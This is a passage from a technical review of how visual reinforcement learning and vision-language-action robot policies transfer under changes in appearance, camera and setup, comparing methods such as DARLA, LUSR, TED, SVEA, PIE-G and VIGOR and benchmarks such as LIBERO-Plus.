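Disentanglement did not predict which policies would transfer. The table gives rank correlations for the reaching task at the end of training. A correlation of 1 means the encoders rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relationship. Each cell has two values because the researchers trained policies both with and without the weight penalty. "DCI" is a standard measure of disentanglement.

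| Test | Correlation of reward with DCI | Same, adjusted for information content |
|---|---|---|
| Colours new to the policy only | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.01 and −0.09 |
| Colours new to the encoder too | −0.01 and −0.03 | 0.01 and −0.07 |

The adjustment compares encoders that are equally informative. Träuble and colleagues measured how accurately a small network could read the true factors, such as the cube's position, from each representation, then removed the part of the reward that this accuracy predicted. More disentangled encoders also tended to be more informative, and the weak correlation in the first row disappeared after the adjustment.

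One could object that nothing makes an ordinary policy head take advantage of separate units, since its first layer can mix them again. The weight penalty was meant to address this by favoring heads that use few inputs. It improved transfer in general, but the improvement was not clearly linked to disentanglement.

A different test of the encoder did predict transfer. The researchers trained small networks on images with some cube colours to read the factors from the representation, then measured the networks' errors on images with other colours. When those colours were new to the encoder, this score had a rank correlation of 0.80 or 0.89 with the policies' reward. The test takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube.

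This score closely resembles Higgins and colleagues' measure of disentanglement. Both involve training a simple model on part of the variation and testing it on the rest. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, an encoder supported transfer if a simple model's predictions from its output stayed accurate under the change. They disagree on whether encoding one factor per unit produces that accuracy. The later study, which tested far more encoders and adjusted for information content, found no evidence that it does.

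This result does not rule out a benefit in other settings. The cube's colour varied at random during training, so training favoured policies that ignored it, even when the encoder was entangled. In DARLA's source domain, cans and hats appeared only in green rooms, so training put less pressure on the policy to ignore the room. Separate units might matter more when training contains a misleading pairing like this.

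In the robot-finger study, a frozen encoder stopped protecting the policy when the new colours were also new to the encoder. A policy's training reward was a useful guide to its reward on new colours only if the encoder had trained on those colours. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped when it had not.

Many policies nevertheless transferred well. When a sphere of a familiar colour replaced the cube, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average, although no encoder had trained on a sphere. With a sphere in colours new to the encoder, almost 70% of policies did so. The researchers also ran 960 of the reaching policies on the real robot, with a red cube, and many came close to the target without any fine-tuning. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders scored well on labelled real images, and about 80% of these placed the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue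 cube. That selection used real-world data, so the 80% is not a strict zero-shot result.

### Discarding what differs between domains

Even when a representation encodes wall colour and object type in separate units, the policy can still use wall colour. *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2021) introduces LUSR, a method that removes such information before the policy trains. LUSR splits the representation into a domain-general part, such as the shape of the road, and a domain-specific part, such as the colour of the grass. The policy receives only the domain-general part.

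The encoder learns the split from images of several domains, grouped by domain. Training swaps the domain-specific parts of two images from the same domain and requires the decoder to rebuild both images correctly. This pushes anything that differs between the two images into the general part. Training also decodes one general part with the domain-specific parts of two different domains, encodes the two resulting images, and penalises any difference between their general parts.

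Xing and colleagues tested this on CarRacing, a simple driving game. They changed the colours of the car, road and background or added patterns such as a red blob. They trained the encoder on 100,000 images from the original game and 100,000 from each of four altered versions, then trained the policy only on the original. Two further versions were new to both the encoder and the policy. One combined all the earlier changes, and the other had a new background colour. Scores are averages over three trained models.

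| Method | Original game | Four versions with images in pre-training | New: all changes combined | New: background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 782 to 807 | 679 | 801 |
| DARLA, β = 10 | 846 | −73 to 646 | −66 | 631 |
| DARLA, β = 30 | 851 | −73 to 835 | −73 | 807 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 817 | 224 to 617 | 333 | 595 |
| Image translation (CycleGAN) | 709 | 704 to 714 | 715 | 672 |

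Only the last two columns are strictly zero-shot. LUSR kept 84% of its score under the combined changes and 99% under the new background. DARLA with β = 30 kept 95% under the new background, so LUSR's advantage there was small. But the same DARLA agent failed completely when the image contained new patterns, while an ordinary variational autoencoder kept part of its score. DARLA's results also varied greatly with β, and choosing β by scores in the altered games would use target data.

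The researchers also tested the policies throughout training. LUSR's transfer stayed steady, while DARLA's gradually got worse. The researchers infer that the policy head relied increasingly on the domain-specific features that DARLA's encoder still supplied. The fruit example has the same weakness, since nothing in the source reward stops the policy from relying on wall colour.

In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, the policies were trained in the evening and tested at noon and in heavy rain. LUSR scored 1,125 in the source and 1,176 and 1,270 in the two targets. DARLA fell from 842 to 194 and 188. Xing and colleagues suggest that a high β removed too much information from these complex images, which would also explain DARLA's lower source score. The evidence from CARLA is more limited because they evaluated only the best of three models for each method, over ten episodes. LUSR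 also has to learn its split from images of several domains, and they did not reserve a separate weather condition as unseen.

*Unified State Representation Learning under Data Augmentation* (2022) builds on LUSR but does not freeze the encoder. The encoder first learns the same kind of split, then continues to train with the policy. An added loss pushes the estimated return for an altered image toward the target for the original, so the reward and the altered images together determine what the encoder keeps.

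### Using time to separate the factors

The impossibility proof assumes that the images are independent samples, but an agent receives them in sequence. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) uses that order as information. Its method, TED, trains the encoder and the policy together, so it also drops DARLA's separation between learning to see and learning to act.

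TED adds a classifier that receives the representations of two observations and has to decide whether they came one directly after the other. Some of the false pairs come from different episodes, so the classifier can reject them by comparing features that stay fixed within an episode, such as colours. Others come from different moments in the same episode, which forces it to use features that change, such as positions. If z and z′ are the two representations, the classifier's score is

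Σᵢ [ |aᵢzᵢ + bᵢz′ᵢ + cᵢ| − (dᵢzᵢ + eᵢ)² ] + constant,

where the other letters are learned weights. Each term looks at a single feature i, so the classifier works best when each feature follows its own pattern over time. In one task, an ordinary linear classifier without this structure also improved generalisation, though by less.

Dunion and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks with a limited range of colours, then switched to new colours and continued training. In many tasks, performance held up immediately after the switch, which is a zero-shot result. In others, it fell and then recovered faster than with existing methods, which shows easier adaptation rather than robustness. The researchers say the initial falls may occur because the policy still gives some weight to the colour features, even when the encoder has separated them from the rest.

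Their measurements also cast doubt on disentanglement scores as a guide to transfer. Adding TED to an algorithm raised its score in all six comparisons, for example from 0.56 to 0.79 on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. But on one version of the cart-and-pole task, TED scored 0.64, compared with 0.86 for DrQ and 0.92 for CURL, which trains an encoder to match different crops of the same image. TED still recovered from the colour change faster than either.

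TED is not guaranteed to separate the factors. The proofs behind its classifier cover either features that behave consistently over time or features that do not, while a reinforcement learning agent encounters both at once. The proofs also usually assume that the factors are independent, but an agent's behaviour links them. For example, if a character always runs to the right, its position depends on the timer.

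More recent work has pursued narrower kinds of separation. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025), which lies outside reinforcement learning, explicitly models hidden factors, such as the domain or environment, that make data differ between settings. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) aims to separate the information a task needs from the rest of the image. *VIGOR* instead trains a model-based agent to keep its representations consistent. It had the highest returns at every difficulty level on the Robosuite arm tasks.

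## Do augmentation, varied simulation and pre-trained vision prevent the failure?

DARLA and its successors are designed to control how an encoder represents a scene. Most other methods are designed to make the encoder or the policy ignore particular differences between images. They may alter the training images, vary the simulator, penalise representations that respond to irrelevant detail, or start from a network trained on photographs. Each approach can greatly reduce the drop in performance under some changes of appearance, but none works under all of them, and most fail when the viewpoint changes.

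### Small shifts and strong distortions

A random shift pads an image at the edges and crops it back to its original size at a random position, so the whole picture moves by a few pixels. DrQ uses random shifts, and RAD uses random crops. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) explains that these methods make training faster and more stable even when the training and test environments are the same. But a shift leaves the colours and the background intact, so it does little to train the policy to ignore them.

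Stronger augmentation changes what the policy should ignore. Random convolution passes the image through a network layer with random weights, which alters colours and textures but leaves shapes in place. Random overlay blends the observation o with an unrelated picture p:

altered image = (1 − α)o + αp.

With α = 0.5, half of each pixel's value comes from the other picture. *Dream to Generalize* (2025), which introduced Dr. G, draws these pictures from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. The background then no longer predicts reward, just as training on both signs of y made the misleading cue useless in the two-cue example.

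Augmentation can also act inside the network. Bertoin and Rachelson add a layer called CLOP after the last convolutional layer. During training, it randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the feature maps, so the policy can't rely on a feature's exact location. On a related image classification problem, they trained a small network on one set of handwritten digits and tested it on another. CLOP raised its accuracy from 81.6% to 91.2%, while two standard regularisers, dropout and batch normalisation, lowered it. The method assumes that the right action stays the same when objects move slightly, which may not hold for a robot inserting a peg.

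### Why strong augmentation disrupts Q-learning

DrQ trains a critic to estimate Q(o, a), the return from taking action a after observing o. The true return is unknown, so training builds a target from the reward r and the critic's own estimate for the next observation, o′:

y = r + γ max Q̄(o′, a′).

The maximum is over the next action a′, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trace much of the instability to altered versions of the next image, o′. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic values the clean next image at 80. The target is then 80.2. If the critic values one altered version at 60 and another at 90, the target becomes 60.4 or 90.1. The same action in the same state can therefore have targets about 30 points apart, depending only on which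 version the program samples. The critic learns from these noisy targets, and its estimates then enter the targets for earlier states.

Strong augmentation also makes the task harder to learn. While the critic's errors are still large, the altered images dominate its updates and can make its estimates less accurate for clean images too.

Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the clean next image and trains the critic to match it from both the clean and the altered current image:

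loss = ½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(aug(o), a) − y)².

The "clean" images still include small random shifts. The policy trains only on these images, but it shares the critic's encoder, so it benefits from what the encoder learns to ignore.

Hansen and colleagues tried six augmentations on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. SVEA learned more efficiently than DrQ in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could catch up by averaging over several altered copies of each image, but this took about six times as long. An earlier method, SODA, keeps strong augmentation out of the critic's objective and uses a separate loss to give an altered image the same representation as the original.

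The table averages their zero-shot scores over the five tasks. In the video test, moving footage replaced the background.

| Method | Strong augmentation | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | None | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | None | 603 | 578 |
| SODA | Random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | Random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA | Random overlay | 889 | 848 |

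Strong augmentation brought large gains, but some of them depended on whether the augmentation matched the test. With random convolution, SODA did far better than DrQ on new colours but no better on videos.

Policies trained with SVEA also did much worse in tests than in training on a simulated robot arm. Hansen and colleagues tested them in 25 environments with different cameras, colours, lighting and backgrounds. When the arm had to push a cube to a mark, DrQ's success rate fell from 76% in training to 26% in the tests, and SVEA's fell from 72% to 48%. DrQ with random convolution but without SVEA's other changes succeeded only 13% of the time even in training. SVEA's success rate fell from 82% to 17% when it used a vision transformer, an encoder that processes an image as a grid of patches.

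Strong augmentation does not always make learning less efficient. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) added it to VRL3, an algorithm with a safeguard against runaway Q-values. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, VRL3 learned about as efficiently with strong augmentation as with random shifts alone.

### Rotations, shifts and new viewpoints

SVEA assumes that the encoder can learn to give an altered image the same representation as the original. Almuzairee and colleagues argue that this works for colour changes but not for shifts or rotations, because the features in a convolutional network move with the image, and SVEA's policy has never trained on features in those new positions. Even with colour changes, the critic's later layers may learn to compensate, which helps the critic but not the policy.

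Their method, SADA, therefore trains the policy on altered images too. The critic judges the policy's actions from the clean image, and the critic's training targets also come from clean images. They trained every method except plain DrQ with rotations, large shifts, random convolution and overlays, then tested the methods on six tasks under 12 visual changes.

| Method | Rotations and shifts | Colours and videos |
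|---|---|---|
| DrQ, no strong augmentation | 184 | 322 |
| DrQ, all inputs augmented | 217 | 246 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| SADA, augmentation for the policy only | 655 | 432 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 |

SVEA trained with rotations but gained little from them, so how an algorithm uses augmentation can matter as much as which augmentation it uses. SADA's result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar changes, because SADA trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels. Moving a camera around a scene also differs from rotating a flat image, because it changes the perspective and reveals hidden surfaces.

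*MoVie* (2023) reports that DrQ-v2 scored 519 and SVEA 312 on a Control Suite task with a new camera position. On another task, in which the camera shook, SVEA scored 102 and DrQ-v2 39. The two methods use different base algorithms, so augmentation may not be the cause of either difference, but SVEA's strong results on new colours did not carry over reliably to new viewpoints. MoVie scored 892 in the first test, but it adapts to images from the target environment, so its score is not zero-shot.

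### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the scene before the simulator draws it. It can move a lamp and its shadows together, or show an object from a new side, which is hard to do by editing a finished image. It requires a simulator whose settings the designer can change.

Work by Tobin and colleagues in 2017 made the approach prominent. According to Hansen and colleagues, a network learned to locate objects in simulated images with randomised appearance, and the variety improved its performance on real images. This tested perception, not a policy trained on reward.

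In DARLA's robot arm experiments, the ordinary A3C agent trained in a simulator that varied the camera, table and object colours. It did almost as well on the real arm as in the simulated test. But the experiments included no agent trained without this variation, so they can't show how much of that success came from randomisation.

Wider variation during training also makes the task harder to learn, so randomisation moves some of the difficulty from transfer to training. This happened with agents trained on all the changes in the Distracting Control Suite at once.

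In *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2024) argue that the data and computation needed to cover variations grow exponentially with the number of factors that vary. Six factors with five values each make 15,625 combinations. A policy may not need training on every combination if it learns to ignore each factor separately, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

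### Grouping observations by what happens next

Randomisation supplies variety but leaves the encoder to work out which differences matter. Bisimulation provides a criterion. Two situations are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar situations afterwards. For situations s and t, the distance is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ].

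R is the reward, and P gives the probabilities of the next situation. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d to measure that distance, so d is defined in terms of itself, and we can find it by starting from a guess of zero and applying the definition repeatedly. If the dynamics are deterministic, W is d between the two next situations.

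The distance d between two images of a robot in the same pose against different wallpaper is zero, because every action earns the same reward and has the same effect in both. If two situations each allow only one action, and their rewards agree for two steps, differ by 1 on the third and agree from then on, the distance with γ = 0.9 is 0.9² = 0.81.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a method from 2020, trains an encoder so that distances between representations match estimates of this quantity. The encoder can learn to ignore wallpaper if the training data contain several wallpapers, but data from a single source domain may contain only one. In the two-cue example, x and y were always equal in the source, so an encoder that kept only y could reproduce every distance and still fail in the target. Sparse rewards cause another problem, because all situations appear to be at distance zero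 from each other until the agent finds some reward.

HRSSM, one of the existing methods tested in *VIGOR*, adds a bisimulation objective to a model based on DreamerV3 and does not need to reconstruct images. Its small lead over DreamerV3 in the Control Suite came entirely from one task, spinning an object with a finger, where HRSSM scored 735 and DreamerV3 scored 268. Across the other five tasks, HRSSM averaged 649 and DreamerV3 averaged 709. These agents trained only on clean scenes, which contain the least irrelevant visual detail for bisimulation to filter out.

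### Hiding the background from a classifier

Adversarial alignment is meant to remove any information that reveals which domain an image came from. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called DARL, which trains a classifier to identify the background from the encoder's representation and trains the encoder to make this impossible.

The encoder and classifier train at the same time through a gradient reversal layer. The layer passes the representation to the classifier unchanged in the forward pass, then multiplies the classifier's gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so the encoder learns to make the classifier's task harder. λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first million steps because the classifier's early gradients are mostly noise. The encoder also trains with the critic, which keeps it from discarding all the information in its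 input.

DARL needs more than one source domain. With four equally common backgrounds, a classifier that can only guess has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the encoder is trained to push the loss up to that level. With a single background, the classifier can always give the same answer and be right, so its loss is zero and the encoder learns nothing from it.

Li and colleagues trained agents on four still backgrounds and tested them on others, including moving video. On a running task, SAC with random cropping lost 74.1% of its return in the test environment whose representations lay furthest from those in training. DARL lost 23.5% in the environment that was furthest for it. The comparison is approximate because the two environments may differ and the researchers used only three seeds. They also tested DBC with random cropping but could not get good results from it on some tasks.

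An encoder trained to discard the features that distinguish four backgrounds may still respond to unusual features of a fifth. Alignment can also remove information that the policy needs. If an agent falls over more often in one domain, its posture helps to identify that domain, so training can push the encoder to discard information about posture.

### Encoders trained on photographs

A photograph collection contains far more visual variety than a single simulator. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduces PIE-G, which uses this variety through a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet. The classifier's weights stay frozen, and the policy learns from an early layer's features, which transferred better than those of later layers. However, the batch normalisation layers keep updating their running averages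 while the policy trains. Those updates would have to stop before a strict zero-shot test, because otherwise they would use images from the target environment.

The table averages the reported scores over five tasks for colours and six for videos. The hard videos also replace the ground.

| Test | DrQ-v2 | SVEA | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 287 | 755 | 785 |
| Easy videos | 329 | 748 | 744 |
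| Hard videos | 76 | 408 | 593 |

PIE-G outperforms SVEA mainly on the hard videos, where its average is 45% higher. The paper reports a 55% improvement because it averages the percentage gains on the separate tasks.

PIE-G uses strong augmentation as well as pre-training, so its large lead over DrQ-v2 reflects both changes. Comparing it with SVEA better shows what pre-training adds, though their base algorithms also differ. On a manipulation task, PIE-G scored 199 in training, 122 when the arm's colours changed, 96 when the platform's colours changed, and 44 when both changed, a 78% loss despite pre-training on photographs.

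RL-ViGen later compared eight methods in one framework, with tasks ranging from driving to controlling a robot hand. PIE-G did best at navigating a realistic building and at using the hand in new surroundings. In a driving simulator, it did worse than SRM, which removes random bands of spatial frequency from its training images. The researchers suggest that PIE-G was less suited to dark roads at night because the ImageNet photographs used to pre-train it contain mostly fine detail. Pre-training thus replaces the limits of the task's training images with those of the pre-training images.

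In the robot-hand tests, nearly every method failed to generalise under large camera changes. The exception was SGQN, which uses saliency maps to train the agent to find the pixels that matter for its decisions. SGQN did poorly in the building and driving tests, where the agent does not appear in its own view. DrQ showed some robustness in the driving test, but the researchers suspect that it produced much the same actions whatever the image, as the blind policies trained on noise did. No method performed best across all the tasks and changes.

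### Consistent predictions in model-based agents

The methods described so far mostly protect a single decision. A model-based agent is also vulnerable because it predicts the representations of future observations from the current one. If an unfamiliar background distorts the first representation, the error carries over from each prediction to the next.

VIGOR modifies TD-MPC2, which plans by comparing predicted sequences of actions. It gives half of each training batch small shifts and the other half shifts followed by random overlays with α = 0.5. From these images, the model predicts the representations of the next three observations. The training target at each step is the representation of the real next image, with only a small shift. For one step, the loss is

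‖f(z, a) − z′‖²,

where z is the current representation, possibly of an overlaid image, f is the model's prediction after action a, and z′ is the target. A second loss, adapted from SODA, keeps the representations of lightly and strongly altered versions of the same frame close together.

Under visual changes, VIGOR averaged 778 on the Control Suite and 132 on Robosuite, compared with 752 and 92 for SRM, its strongest competitor. VIGOR's 44% lead on Robosuite falls to 16% when measured by the interquartile mean, and the peg-in-hole task accounts for 63% of its Robosuite total. VIGOR still had the highest average on each of the ten tasks, but it led SRM by only 0.3 points on pole balancing. Applying the same method to DreamerV3 raised its average from 635 to 768 on the Control Suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite.

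Tests on two tasks from each benchmark show what the two losses contribute.

| Version | Control Suite, easy | Control Suite, hard | Robosuite, easy | Robosuite, hard | Robosuite, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 864 | 781 | 332 | 237 | 146 |
| Without the encoder loss | 827 | 714 | 312 | 194 | 128 |
| Without the prediction loss | 816 | 652 | 129 | 109 | 96 |
| Without either | 731 | 522 | 74 | 83 | 80 |

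The prediction loss matters most on Robosuite. Without it, training with overlays did no better there than VIGOR trained with small shifts alone. Even the full version's score fell 56% from the easy level to the extreme level. It was also still weak on hard video, where SimGRL scored higher.

VIGOR's robustness stayed strong on three tasks when random convolution or SRM's frequency masking replaced the overlays. This is a useful check, but the paper overstates the result by calling the robustness "augmentation-agnostic". Overlays still worked better than convolution, and on Robosuite, small shifts alone gave only 47% of the full score. Overlays, convolution and frequency masking also all change appearance and leave the geometry intact, so testing them shows little about the camera rotations that VIGOR could not handle.

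### How much the designers already know

The main objection to these results is that strong augmentation can bring in knowledge of the target without using any target data. Hansen and colleagues say they expect better generalisation if the training alterations are varied enough to overlap with the changes in the test. The benchmarks are public, so anyone can look at the test images before choosing an augmentation.

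In SODA, changing the augmentation from random convolution to overlays raised the video score from 583 to 810, with the same algorithm, tasks and tests. Overlays and the video test both put unrelated natural scenes behind the agent. The test was still zero-shot, because the frozen policies had never trained on its footage, but the designers had anticipated the type of change.

It is reasonable to train a policy on the type of change it will face in use. A company that knows its robots will work in cluttered rooms should train them with clutter. But good results on that type of change don't show that the policy has learned to ignore whatever is irrelevant. Testing that requires changes unlike the augmentation, such as new camera angles after training on varied colours. SVEA's results under such changes were poor or mixed, and most methods in RL-ViGen failed when the changes were large. In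 DARL's milder test, policies trained on still backgrounds lost less performance than SAC's when the backgrounds moved.

Tuning can also bring in knowledge of the target. If a researcher tries ten equally good settings, and chance moves each average test score with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of the ten will look about 23 points better than it really is, on average. VIGOR's lead over SRM in the Control Suite is 26 points. There is no evidence here that VIGOR's settings were chosen this way, but a lead of that size is convincing only if they were fixed before the test. RL-ViGen warns that competition on a few benchmarks encourages methods that fit those benchmarks. It reports that algorithms considered the best on earlier tests were less effective on its own, which is consistent with such fitting, though harder tasks could have the same effect.

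Batra and Sukhatme's method, ALDA, uses no augmentation. It learns separate, or disentangled, factors and uses an associative memory to map unfamiliar values back to ones from training. They report zero-shot generalisation on difficult visual changes and argue mathematically that augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends ALDA to policies that imitate demonstrations and tests it on a real robot under visual changes. Without augmentation, researchers can't use knowledge of the test to choose one, but they could still choose settings that suit the test.

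### A policy that ignores the image

Byrd and colleagues propose a reward-based policy that never uses the image, so it doesn't require guessing what the target will look like. It achieved 95% of the return of a policy with full state information when moving a point to a goal, 70% when driving a car, and 66% on the pole task.

The policy infers its position from changes in the reward. If the reward depends on the distance to a goal, one reading gives a distance but no direction, so the agent has to move and compare readings. This is harder with more state dimensions. With a fixed length of history, the policy reached 98.7% of the maximum reward on the point task in one dimension and 57.2% in six.

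The same driving policy also worked without retraining when a three-dimensional view replaced the flat one, and when it steered a simulated mobile robot through scans of two real buildings. When only the colours changed, its average driving score fell from 775 to 716. The colours cannot have caused this drop, because the policy never received them. The standard deviations were 225 and 264 over 50 trials, so a difference of that size can easily arise by chance. With similar variation, a small drop for a policy that does use images could also easily be due to chance.

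The policy also needs an informative reward at every step after deployment, so Byrd and colleagues replaced the driving game's sparse reward with one based on the car's distance from the next waypoint and its angle to the track. In the building scans, they again based the reward on the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints, and they assume a real robot could get its position from a localisation system.

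They also tried estimating the reward from images. A reward estimator trained on 100,000 samples from the target let the policy score 736 on the pole task, compared with 836 in the source. A policy that relied on an estimate of the full state scored 189, no better than random actions. Because the estimator is trained on target data, this is adaptation and not a zero-shot result. If the estimator or the localisation system relies on a camera, a later change in appearance can still mislead the policy through the reward it receives.

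## Do large pre-trained policies still fail under input shift?

Policies built on large networks pre-trained on images and text still fail under some input changes. They often cope with new backgrounds and lighting, but most fail much more often when a camera moves. Whether training them with reinforcement learning rather than imitation makes them more robust depends on what changes, and the evidence is mixed for changes in appearance.

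### How these policies work

PIE-G used pre-training only for its image encoder. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and a written instruction into robot movements, most of the network is pre-trained.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Two image encoders turn the camera image into features. A small network converts these into a form that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, can process along with the instruction. OpenVLA divides each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 intervals and assigns a token to each, so the language model predicts an action the way it would predict the next word. Another VLA, π0, adds a smaller network called an action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it into continuous movements.

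OpenVLA trained on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories and then on demonstrations of the test tasks. In both stages it learned to reproduce recorded actions and received no reward. Most VLAs also learn by imitation, so testing them under input shift shows whether scale and pre-training prevent failures, but not how reinforcement learning affects a policy.

Imitation, like reward, does not always determine which cues a policy learns to use. If the camera was in the same place in every demonstration, a policy can match the recorded actions by using an object's position in the image, without inferring its position in the room.

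### Seven changes to the same tasks

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Fei and colleagues altered the tasks in seven ways and tested ten VLAs on them with no further training. Nine were trained without reinforcement learning, mainly by imitation. The tenth, RIPT-VLA, adds a stage of reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column shows the average drop across all ten models.

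| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | RIPT-VLA | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 97.5 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 58.3 | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 36.7 | 60 |
| Sensor noise, such as blur or fog | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 30 |
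| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 87.9 | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 80.1 | 25 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 90.4 | 23 |

Changes to the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise affect only the images, and rewording affects only the instruction, so all five are input shifts. A new starting pose also changes the movements the arm has to make, and a new layout may move the target. A policy could perceive those scenes correctly and still lack a suitable movement, so the large loss from starting pose is weaker evidence of a perception failure than the loss from camera changes. Some of the camera changes were large, moving the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away.

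OpenVLA-OFT's score of 59.7% under camera changes overstates how well it handles a new viewpoint, because the test moved only the camera facing the scene and left the view from the robot's wrist camera unchanged. The version without a wrist camera scored 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time using the wrist camera alone. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero.

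The small loss under rewording is also misleading, because a policy that ignores its instruction can pass that test, just as the simulated bodies that ignored the image lost nothing when video replaced the floor. Given a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When the researchers changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models usually went for the original object. This last test sets a new task, so it goes beyond an input shift.

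Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of input changes and found that it succeeded less often than the product of the separate effects would predict, as in the Distracting Control Suite.

### Later scores on the same benchmark

More varied demonstrations reduced some of these losses. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT by imitation on over 20,000 further demonstrations, which included changes to the camera, lighting, background, instruction wording and image noise, as well as extra objects. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The extra data contained no new starting poses, and success under those rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new training cameras differed from the test cameras by 5 degrees, so the camera result shows that the model can interpolate between familiar views but is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar kinds of views.

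Newer models have improved without training on the altered tasks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 69.6% of the final benchmark, which has 10,030 altered tasks. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a model that also receives a structured demonstration of the task as input. It scored 23.5 points higher than StarVLA-OFT, a similar model, under camera changes but only 0.1 points higher under new layouts, where the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

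VLAs differ in how vulnerable they are to camera changes. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026), trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, scored 77.2% under camera changes but 53.5% under new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. Its total of 69.2% is almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's, so the total scores don't show that the two models fail under different changes.

### Equal scores on clean tasks

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models under 22 perturbations, each at three severities. It used released models and applied the perturbations only during testing, so the results compare finished systems, not training methods. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on the clean tasks and from 40% to 63% when averaged over the perturbations.

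Two of the models, CogACT and AVA-VLA, scored 94% and 95% on the clean tasks but 58% and 50% under perturbation. Chen and colleagues present this as a change of rank, but the clean test could not reliably rank the two models, because each ran only 200 clean episodes and one percentage point is just two episodes. The gap of almost nine points under perturbation is much more reliable, because each model ran 13,200 perturbed episodes. Two policies can therefore have similar clean scores even when one is considerably more robust.

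Some of this loss has causes other than input shift. Ten perturbations alter the images, four alter the instruction, and three alter the robot's reported state, such as its joint angles. The others delay or disturb the robot's actions, change how objects move, or add objects. Some of the input changes also remove information. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, leaving models with 33% of their clean success on average, but it also hides details that no policy could recover from that image. Similarly, an ambiguous instruction may not specify which task to do.

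Results also varied widely between models. Under motion blur, the models kept an average of 46% of their clean success, but individual models ranged from 2% to 69%. When the instruction contained distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost completely even at the mildest level, while the other five kept about 60% to 73% of their success. OpenVLA-OFT's failure is surprising given the finding that it can largely ignore its instruction. The two tests used different text and software, but together they suggest that a network can ignore the meaning of its instruction and still fail when the instruction contains unfamiliar words.

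### Changes to the robot itself

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the robot's hardware and setup. They varied 11 properties, such as the position of the cameras, the height of the table and the strength of the motors' response, at five severities. The pooled success rate of eight released models fell from 93.2% with the original setup to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as severity rose. The models tolerated slight drift in the setup, losing only 1.8 percentage points at the lowest severity.

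Moving the scene camera reduced success the most, to 45% at the middle severity. Some of the other changes are not input shifts. For example, a miscalibrated controller that rotates every command by 10 degrees changes the effect of each action but not the images the policy sees in any given state.

The benchmark also shows that training on varied images can help a policy handle new views from one camera but not from another. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a model of the same design trained further on the altered demonstrations from *LIBERO-Plus*. Averaged over severities, the extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the scene camera moved, and from 70.1% to 86.7% when it turned. When the wrist camera moved, success was 73.0% without the extra training and 72.3% with it.

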